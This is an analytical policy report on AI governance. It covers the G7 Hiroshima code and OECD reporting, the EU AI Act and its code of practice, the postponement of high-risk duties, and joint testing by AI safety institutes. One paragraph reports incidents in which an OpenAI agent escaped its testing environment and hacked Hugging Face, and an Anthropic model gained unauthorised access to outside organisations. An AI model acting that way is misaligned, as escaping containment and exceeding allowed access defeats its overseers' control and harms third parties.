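The documents of 30 October were less explicit. The code calls on companies to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", but it sets no date for those approaches and lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) urges developers to commit to the code without mentioning that it might be temporary. The Commission said the same day that the code would "complement" the binding rules the EU was finalising. The stopgap had a likely end in the EU, where negotiators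 were six weeks from a deal on the AI Act, but the United States accepted the code's wording with no comparable law close to adoption.

### What companies report to the OECD

The G7 leaders endorsed the code before they had any way of checking whether companies followed it. According to the UK government (2024), the G7 gave this work to the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the code.

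The questions follow the code's eleven actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The original version grouped them into seven areas, which CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released a simpler version that separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use them. The new version made reporting easier for small firms but also extended the scheme well beyond the developers for whom the G7 wrote the code.

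By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from about 44 organisations. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, it appears, Google. Most of the others, such as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea, do not make advanced models. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. Participation may therefore depend partly on how hard the host government recruits.

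Meta, xAI and Mistral have not reported, and neither has any Chinese developer. Companies in India, Israel and South Korea, which are also outside the G7, have used the scheme, so China's absence from the G7 does not by itself explain why its developers have not. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to complete the new version, but only about twenty of them had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral and Amazon were among those that pledged but had not completed it by the end of November, although Amazon had filed a report in 2025.

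A report shows what an organisation is willing to state publicly about its practices. Readers can compare two companies, or one company's answers in different years, and can confront a company with its own answer if events contradict it. They cannot tell from the report whether the answer was true, because the OECD does not verify submissions before publishing them. The OECD also warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes the organisation's 2025 analysis of 20 reports as preliminary, and that analysis also relies on unverified answers. A missing report does not prove bad practice, since a company may follow the code without completing the questionnaire.

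### The attempt to replace binding duties

France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November 2023, nineteen days after the G7 endorsed the code, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted to keep binding rules on foundation models out of the AI Act. Foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. EU negotiators had already agreed on stricter duties for the most powerful ones, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. European Parliament officials walked out when the three governments pushed for a different approach, Brussels Signal (2023) reported.

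Italy, France and Germany argued in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. They suggested that these codes could follow the principles from the G7's Hiroshima process. They did not cite the G7's own code of conduct, but the difference is small because G7 officials had built that code on the same principles.

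Under the three governments' plan, every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, what it can do and how it performed in tests for bias and security. A new AI governance body could check the cards, and anyone who noticed a breach could report it. Developers would face no penalties at first. If they repeatedly broke their transparency commitments during an observation period without correcting the breaches, the EU could create penalties after studying what had gone wrong. The governments also opposed a stricter tier of rules for the most powerful models.

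This was more than a purely voluntary code and included a possible route to penalties. But the governments did not say how long the observation period would last or promise that penalties would follow it. Creating penalties would probably have needed a new EU decision, which governments that disliked the result could have resisted. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against the plan.

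The European Parliament wanted binding rules in the law itself, and largely got them in December. Article 53 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for models with systemic risk. The Act therefore has the two tiers that the three governments opposed, and it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual turnover.

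Parts of the final law resemble their proposal. The documentation duty is close to a model card, companies can use a code to show compliance, and the power to fine took effect a year after the duties did. Negotiators might have chosen all of this anyway, since new EU laws often take effect gradually and the draft Act already provided for codes of conduct.

The Hiroshima process also seems unlikely to have changed the three governments' minds. European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been pressing for lighter rules, and the governments cited the draft Act's article on codes of conduct alongside the G7. They would probably have made much the same argument without the G7, but with a less prestigious source to cite.

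### The G7's list of risks in the AI Act

The Hiroshima code also helped the side that wanted binding rules. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, and most of the list uses the G7's wording. Both the code and the recital mention models that replicate themselves or train other models, and describe a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

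Recitals create no duties, but this one helps regulators and courts decide which systemic risks developers have to assess under Article 55. If a company claimed that self-replication was too speculative to assess, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these duties, could point out that the G7 named that risk in 2023.

### The EU's code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act are too general to tell a developer exactly what to do, so the Act provides for more detailed codes of practice. The AI Office must consider international approaches when it helps draft them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security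 corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

| Action in the Hiroshima code | Closest EU text | Binding duty behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Test for risks and reduce them | Code of practice, safety and security chapter | Article 55 |
| Monitor systems and share information on incidents | Same chapter, mainly through reports to the AI Office | Article 55 |
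| Adopt risk-management policies | Same chapter | Article 55 |
| Protect model weights | Same chapter | Article 55 |
| Publish reports on abilities and limits | Transparency chapter, mainly through documents for regulators and companies that build on the model | Article 53 |
| Protect intellectual property | Copyright chapter | Article 53 |
| Mark AI-generated content | A separate EU code of practice | Article 50 |
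| Support safety research, global goals and technical standards | No close match | None |

The EU code most resembles the G7's Hiroshima code on safety and least resembles it on public reporting. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should publish their test results, whereas much of the EU documentation goes only to the authorities. The EU code is more exact about safety. Its signatories commit to deciding in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept and to giving the AI Office a report on each model. The similarities do not prove that the experts who drafted the EU code worked from the Hiroshima code, because they also had the AI Act and companies' existing safety policies.

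### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, named 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed and that xAI had accused the EU of "overreach" in the rest of the code.

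The European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the code in April 2026 and 21 in September. It listed xAI separately both times. Eight names had disappeared and one was new. None of the eight was a well-known developer, so the drop hardly changes the code's coverage of advanced models. Meta and the large Chinese developers were still not on the list.

Mistral signed all of the EU code and xAI signed one chapter, but neither has filed a report under the OECD scheme. Of the code's 21 full signatories in September, only six, counting Google, had reported to the OECD by the end of November. The legal benefit of signing the code is a likely reason for the difference, though many signatories are small European firms that may have had no interest in a G7 scheme.

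### What a signature is worth

The European Commission promised to treat signatories that fell short of the code as acting in good faith for the first year. That concession ended in August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. A signatory can still show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code.

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, so it has the same legal duties as the signatories but has to show compliance in another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies outside the code could compare their own measures with it and explain the gaps. They may also get more requests for information and model access. The code is therefore a practical benchmark even for a company that rejected it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny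 and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies face pressure to sign, but Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature show that they can resist it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It expected companies to have signed the code or found another way to comply, and asked extra questions about models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

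Companies that sign the code can still receive such requests. In October the Commission revealed that it had sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

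Both companies also have 2026 reports on the OECD's list. The OECD publishes whatever a company submits, while the AI Office can demand missing information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that refuses to answer.

### How to tell displacement from preparation

The wording of a voluntary code is a poor guide to its effect, because EU politicians used the same G7 work both to oppose binding duties and to explain them. The effect is clearer from what happens to the binding duty. A code displaces a duty when someone with power over a law successfully uses the code as a reason to drop, narrow or delay that duty. A code serves as preparation when legislators put its content into a binding text, or when companies use it to meet a duty that would remain if they abandoned the code.

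By this test, the French, German and Italian paper was a failed attempt at displacement. The three governments, which had votes on the AI Act, cited the Hiroshima principles as a basis for self-regulation, but the duties stayed in the Act. The attempt could have succeeded, because the three had enough weight among EU governments to make a deal difficult, and a weaker Parliament might have accepted their plan.

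The EU code of practice clearly serves as preparation for enforcing the AI Act. If Mistral withdrew its signature from the code, Articles 53 and 55 of the Act would still apply to it. The code is poor evidence that voluntary codes lead to laws, because the EU adopted the Act more than a year before the experts finished the code. Recital 110 of the Act is better evidence, because legislators copied from an earlier G7 text, though they had already intended to regulate general-purpose AI models.

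A code can also displace part of a law that has already passed. If the EU code is lenient and the AI Office accepts it as proof of compliance, companies may have to do less than Articles 53 and 55 could require. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, recommended the code to companies as "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies' involvement probably made the code more workable, but it also gave them influence over the standard that the AI Office now applies to them. A decision against a signatory that had followed the code would show that the AI Office does not treat the code as all that the law requires.

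Displacement is hardest to detect where no government has proposed a law. Congress has passed no general law on advanced models since the G7 endorsed the Hiroshima code, and Japan's AI law of 2025 has no penalties for developers. The code may have made both governments more comfortable without stricter rules, but Congress had not passed a general law before the code existed either. Stronger evidence would be a minister or legislator saying on record that they dropped a planned bill because companies had promised to follow the code.

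## How waiting for technical standards postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems six days before they were due to apply in August 2026. Technical standards were supposed to help makers of these systems meet the duties, but none yet had legal effect. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, already had a code of practice explaining how to meet their own duties when those began to apply in August 2025.

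### What a standard adds to the law

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications cannot tell from this wording how many errors are acceptable or how to count them. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request.

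After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal (European Commission). A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities have to accept that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a company that proves compliance in its own way has to defend every choice itself. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The paper calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

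The standards also affect who checks some products. A company that makes software for recognising faces at a distance may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Without them it must hire an outside assessment body, and EU governments were late in approving those bodies too.

### Three calendars

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, with experts from more than 20 countries. ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations, were already working on AI, and European committees often adopt their texts. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allowed the use of international texts only if they fitted the Act's definitions, requirements and aims, as well as EU values. American and Chinese experts help write the international texts and have no reason to follow the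 AI Act, so JTC 21 often had to adapt those texts or write its own.

Using an international text also ties the European timetable to the international one. By autumn 2025, JTC 21 had written its own draft on quality management (the procedures a company uses to keep its systems compliant) and a joint draft with ISO and IEC on logging (the automatic recording of what a system does). Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that experts had agreed on the joint draft, but its ballot was still weeks away when the European draft went out for consultation.

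The legal deadlines were set with little regard for either process. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The AI Act was still under negotiation then, and the experts did not have its final text until July 2024. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of significant delays.

The Commission updated its request for standards to match the final law on 23 June 2025, eleven months after the law was published and two months after the first deadline had passed. It then gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August, about ten weeks, to finish ten sets of standards. They missed that deadline too, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

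In September 2025 CEN and CENELEC told national officials that they expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to the presentation *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and companies would have needed time before then to apply the standards. The presentation attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many new experts who had never drafted a standard. It gave the second deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the Commission's decision.

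The following month the two organisations adopted what they called exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the consultation stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. Companies can legally rely on even a rushed standard once the Commission cites it, including when its drafters already know what they want to correct.

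The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was finished first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 and called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. But the standard gave no presumption of conformity until the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, EPRS still counted it as the only one. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from JTC 21, but the documents it names include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which do not give companies a presumption of conformity.

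The other drafts were at different stages on 10 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation. The committee was working through comments on the computer vision draft. The drafts on bias and data quality were with the Commission, and Danish Standards expected their consultations to begin in September.

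EN 18286 took about a year from the start of consultation to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the standards on bias and data quality in autumn 2027, only weeks before the first postponed duties apply. Skipping the final vote could save some months. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to renew it for any standards unfinished by then.

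### Six days before the deadline

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. National governments agreed on a negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and the two responsible Parliament committees adopted their report five days later (EPRS, 2026). Talks on 28 and 29 April failed, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council of the EU on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

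An EU law normally enters into force twenty days after publication unless it sets another date. Under that rule, the AI Omnibus would have entered into force on 13 August, and the old duties would have applied for eleven days. Legislators therefore shortened the wait to three days.

Until late July, companies had to plan for two possible deadlines. A supplier of credit-scoring software that stopped preparing in November 2025 was relying on a law that had not yet passed, and when talks failed in April, it was about three months from the old deadline. A competitor that kept preparing had to work without standards and may have to redo some of that work when they are published.

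### A trigger or fixed dates

The European Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the support available to companies. The duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission decided that enough support was in place, and to systems built into regulated products twelve months after that decision. Without such a decision, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

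For example, a decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the duties on stand-alone systems six months later, on 1 September, three months before the latest start date of 2 December. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when those duties started, because the six months would have ended after the latest start date.

This design would have let duties begin as soon as companies had the means to meet them. But companies would have been certain of only six months' notice. The Commission would also have had wide discretion over when part of the law began, because it could have treated its own guidelines as sufficient support, even without any standards. Experts from companies subject to the duties also help write the standards, so the design would have given them some influence over the start date.

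Legislators removed the trigger and kept the two latest dates. In Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they mention legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, and ask the Commission to have support ready in time, but do not discuss the abandoned trigger.

Fixed dates probably added little delay, because the Commission was unlikely to declare the full set of standards ready before June 2027. By late October 2026, one standard had been cited and two drafts were only just reaching consultation. With fixed dates, another late standard cannot delay the duties unless legislators pass a new amendment. However, they have just passed one because standards were late, and companies may expect them to do it again.

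### What moved and what did not

| Duty | Old date | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
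| A national "sandbox" in each country, where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |
| The original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Same | None |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same | None |
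| Commission's power to fine makers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Same | None |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Same | None |

The duties on general-purpose models matter most for preventing severe harm, and the EU did not change their timetable. On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules then in force, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, warned companies that the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied.

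The duties for general-purpose models could start on time partly because they did not depend on standards from CEN and CENELEC. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It relied instead on the code of practice, which took less than a year to write. The code gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, because following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The comparison suggests that the decision to wait for full standards caused much of the delay to the high-risk duties, although the code concerns a small number of developers, while high-risk systems range from exam software to medical scanners.

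For some products the postponement will be permanent. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus extends the exemption to new copies of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old dates, that tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using the exempt tool after that. The exemption may have limited effect, since many AI products change a great deal within a year or two.

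Legislators treated machinery differently. They took AI in machines such as industrial robots out of the Act's main high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also publish, by 1 August 2027, guidance on how the Act fits with other product laws. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties on stand-alone systems begin.

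### Why the EU postponed the duties

The official explanation for the postponement is that the standards were late, and the dates support it. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines before the Commission proposed the delay, and had told governments that the standards would not be ready in time. The proposal and the final regulation also cite the late appointment of national authorities, which would have left some companies with no regulator to ask.

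The EU had alternatives to postponing the duties when the standards were late. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in that case, and these also give a presumption of conformity. *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that officials told members of the European Parliament in October 2025 that they lacked the time and resources to write them. Legislators could also have let the duties begin on time with lenient enforcement at first, as the Commission did for signatories of the code of practice.

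Concern for competitiveness helps to explain why the EU preferred a delay. The Commission presented the AI Omnibus as part of a programme to strengthen the European economy by reducing regulatory burdens, and estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. Some of the other changes it proposed were unrelated to standards, such as ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use, which had applied since February 2025. Legislators kept a weaker version of that duty. These changes are direct evidence that the Commission wanted to lighten the Act, but not that it would have postponed the high-risk duties if the standards had been ready.

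Companies asked for a delay, but the evidence does not show how much their lobbying mattered. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be none. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for stand-alone systems. It already knew in July that the standards were late, so their lateness alone does not explain the change of position, although the second missed deadline and the September forecast made it harder to ignore. The Commission also reported many private meetings with interested groups in 2025, and 513 responses to its final call for evidence, but the responses came from a wide range of groups and the total does not show how many asked for a delay.

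Because companies help write the standards, a related suspicion is that they could slow the drafting and then cite the missing standards as a reason for delay. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

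American trade pressure is the explanation for the delay with the weakest support. The US administration had criticised the EU's technology rules throughout 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission proposed the delay less than three months later. However, the Commission did not mention the United States in its stated reasons, and the EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which affect the large American developers most. American firms that sell hiring and credit software also benefit from the delay, so trade pressure may have made the proposal more attractive. Showing that it caused the delay would require evidence such as a negotiating record or an official's account.

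Most plausibly, late standards created the problem, and concern about competitiveness made postponement the preferred solution. Lobbying probably reinforced that preference. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier.

The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing, yet legislators soon chose between a trigger and fixed dates. The Commission's memorandum estimated the savings but not the harm that the high-risk duties might have prevented during the delay. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the systems covered would stay the same, but this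 overlooks people who apply for jobs or loans before the duties take effect.

The delay should at least give the experts time to finish the standards. In December 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) expected the delay to have little effect on JTC 21's work (*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

### Other governments

No other government is known to have changed its own AI timetable in response to the EU's delay. The British government sent its parliament a memorandum on the proposal, *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)*, but the United Kingdom had no comparable high-risk duties to postpone. Colorado delayed its high-risk AI law from February to June 2026, but it did so in August 2025, before the Commission proposed the EU's delay.

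Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt EU laws that affect the internal market, and the EU marked the AI Omnibus as one of these. If they adopt the amended Act, they will get the later dates without deciding separately to wait.

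## How safety institutes agree tests before rules

Governments may agree on how to measure what an AI model can do even when they cannot agree on what its developer must do. A law can require a company to reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon, but a regulator needs an accepted test for that ability before it can enforce the duty. If public institutes agree on the test first, legislators can refer to it and have one less issue to settle. For high-risk systems, the EU set the duties first and then had to delay them because the standards were not ready.

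### The summits and the network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was almost a by-product of the AI summits. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. In Seoul in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and the network's founders built on it when they met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Guey and colleagues class the network as a body that selects members by shared values.

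The founders described their institutes as "technical organisations". They planned to work on research, joint testing, shared guidance (including on how to interpret tests) and wider participation by other countries. They promised to share results only "as appropriate" and did not mention legislation.

| Date | Place | Summit result | Network activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley | Declaration on AI risks | None yet |
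| May 2024 | Seoul | Safety pledges by 16 companies | Statement of intent on safety science |
| November 2024 | San Francisco | No summit | Launch and first joint test |
| February 2025 | Paris | Statement that the US and UK refused to sign | Second joint test |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | No summit | Third joint test |
| December 2025 | San Diego | No summit | New name agreed |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | Voluntary declaration | List of agreed principles and open questions |
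| July 2026 | Seoul | No summit | First best-practice guidance |

The Paris meeting is the best example of governments cooperating on tests while disagreeing on policy. The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the political statement (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). That same week, the network published a test that the British institute had helped lead, with American officials helping to analyse the results.

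### New names and purposes

Both governments then changed their institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

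The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much as before, it would sign voluntary testing agreements with companies and study risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also told it to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

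In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a stronger focus on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names, so politics may have played a part too. A narrower purpose probably made it easier to keep all ten members, but it also moved the network further from deciding how anyone should respond to a dangerous result.

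### One model, three scores

A pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes showed that institutes can disagree even about a simple test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores.

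| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from unintended differences in how the teams ran the test. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they compared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

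Debugging could not remove the reading gap because it came from deliberate choices about how to instruct the model. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American team was therefore closer to measuring the best the model could do, while the others were closer to measuring what an ordinary user might get.

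A legislator would have to choose between those two aims. Suppose a law imposed safety duties on any model scoring above 80 on the reading test. Llama would be covered on the American result and exempt on the other two, although all three teams tested the same model. The law would have to specify the instructions as well as the score. (This is only an illustration, since the participants chose easy, well-worn benchmarks to practise working together and did not test for dangerous abilities.)

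In the second exercise, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. They used an AI model to grade the answers and then had people who knew each language check the grades. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the reviewers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The participants warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a system was unsafe or fit for release, which is a judgement a regulator has to make.

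The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led a study of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. One task asked an agent to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. In its best language, one model behaved safely about 57 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best rate in the earlier exercise, which used conversation only, was about 99 per cent. The two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. A law that accepted automated grading alone would therefore pass some agents that human reviewers would fail.

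The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran a separate set of hacking tests on two open models and varied the settings. Most changes made little difference, but raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance and not the other's. The affected model is Model E in Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) but Model F in UK AISI's summary, so one of them must have the labels reversed. The testers also found faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

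The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, whose results came out six weeks after CAISI received its new instructions. No public explanation is known, and the timing may be a coincidence. The United States is still a member of the network, and the testers used CAISI's version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

### A tester that can also fine

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents the EU AI Office as a member with expertise in evaluating general-purpose models. The AI Office also enforces the AI Act against the makers of those models, which sets it apart in a network of technical bodies. Its own tests of a model can therefore lead to a fine.

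Joint testing gives its staff practice for that work. It could also make their findings harder for a company to dispute, because institutes in London and Singapore also use the same method.

The drawback is that companies, which voluntarily let the British and American institutes test unreleased models, might allow less testing if they thought the findings could reach an enforcement authority in Brussels. So far the risk seems small. The AI Office's joint hacking tests used openly available models, members have no duty to pass on confidential results, and the AI Office is not known to have used the network's information against a company.

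CAISI is in an awkward position because it is supposed to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, yet it belongs to a group whose methods the AI Office could use to enforce EU law against American developers. It might therefore try to keep the group's shared guidance general. It might also want a say in methods that European officials will use anyway, which would be a good reason to stay in the group.

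### Whether the tests have reached the law

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took twenty months to publish its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks and record their settings. It suggests, for example, keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the questions unseen until the final test, so that evaluators do not tune their instructions to the questions they will report on.

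The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model makes people better at causing harm. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which the founders made a priority in 2024. Legislators most need help with interpretation, because someone has to decide which score is too dangerous. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

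In Europe, the clearest influence is that of the rules on the network. The network's guidance cites the EU code of practice, which is a year older and already required developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The AI Office's earlier work with other institutes may have informed the code, but there is no public evidence of this, and no sign that the AI Office has since adopted the network's guidance.

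The American route from testing to law is more direct, though it goes through CAISI rather than the network. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). President Trump then signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. ArcaMax reported that, days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

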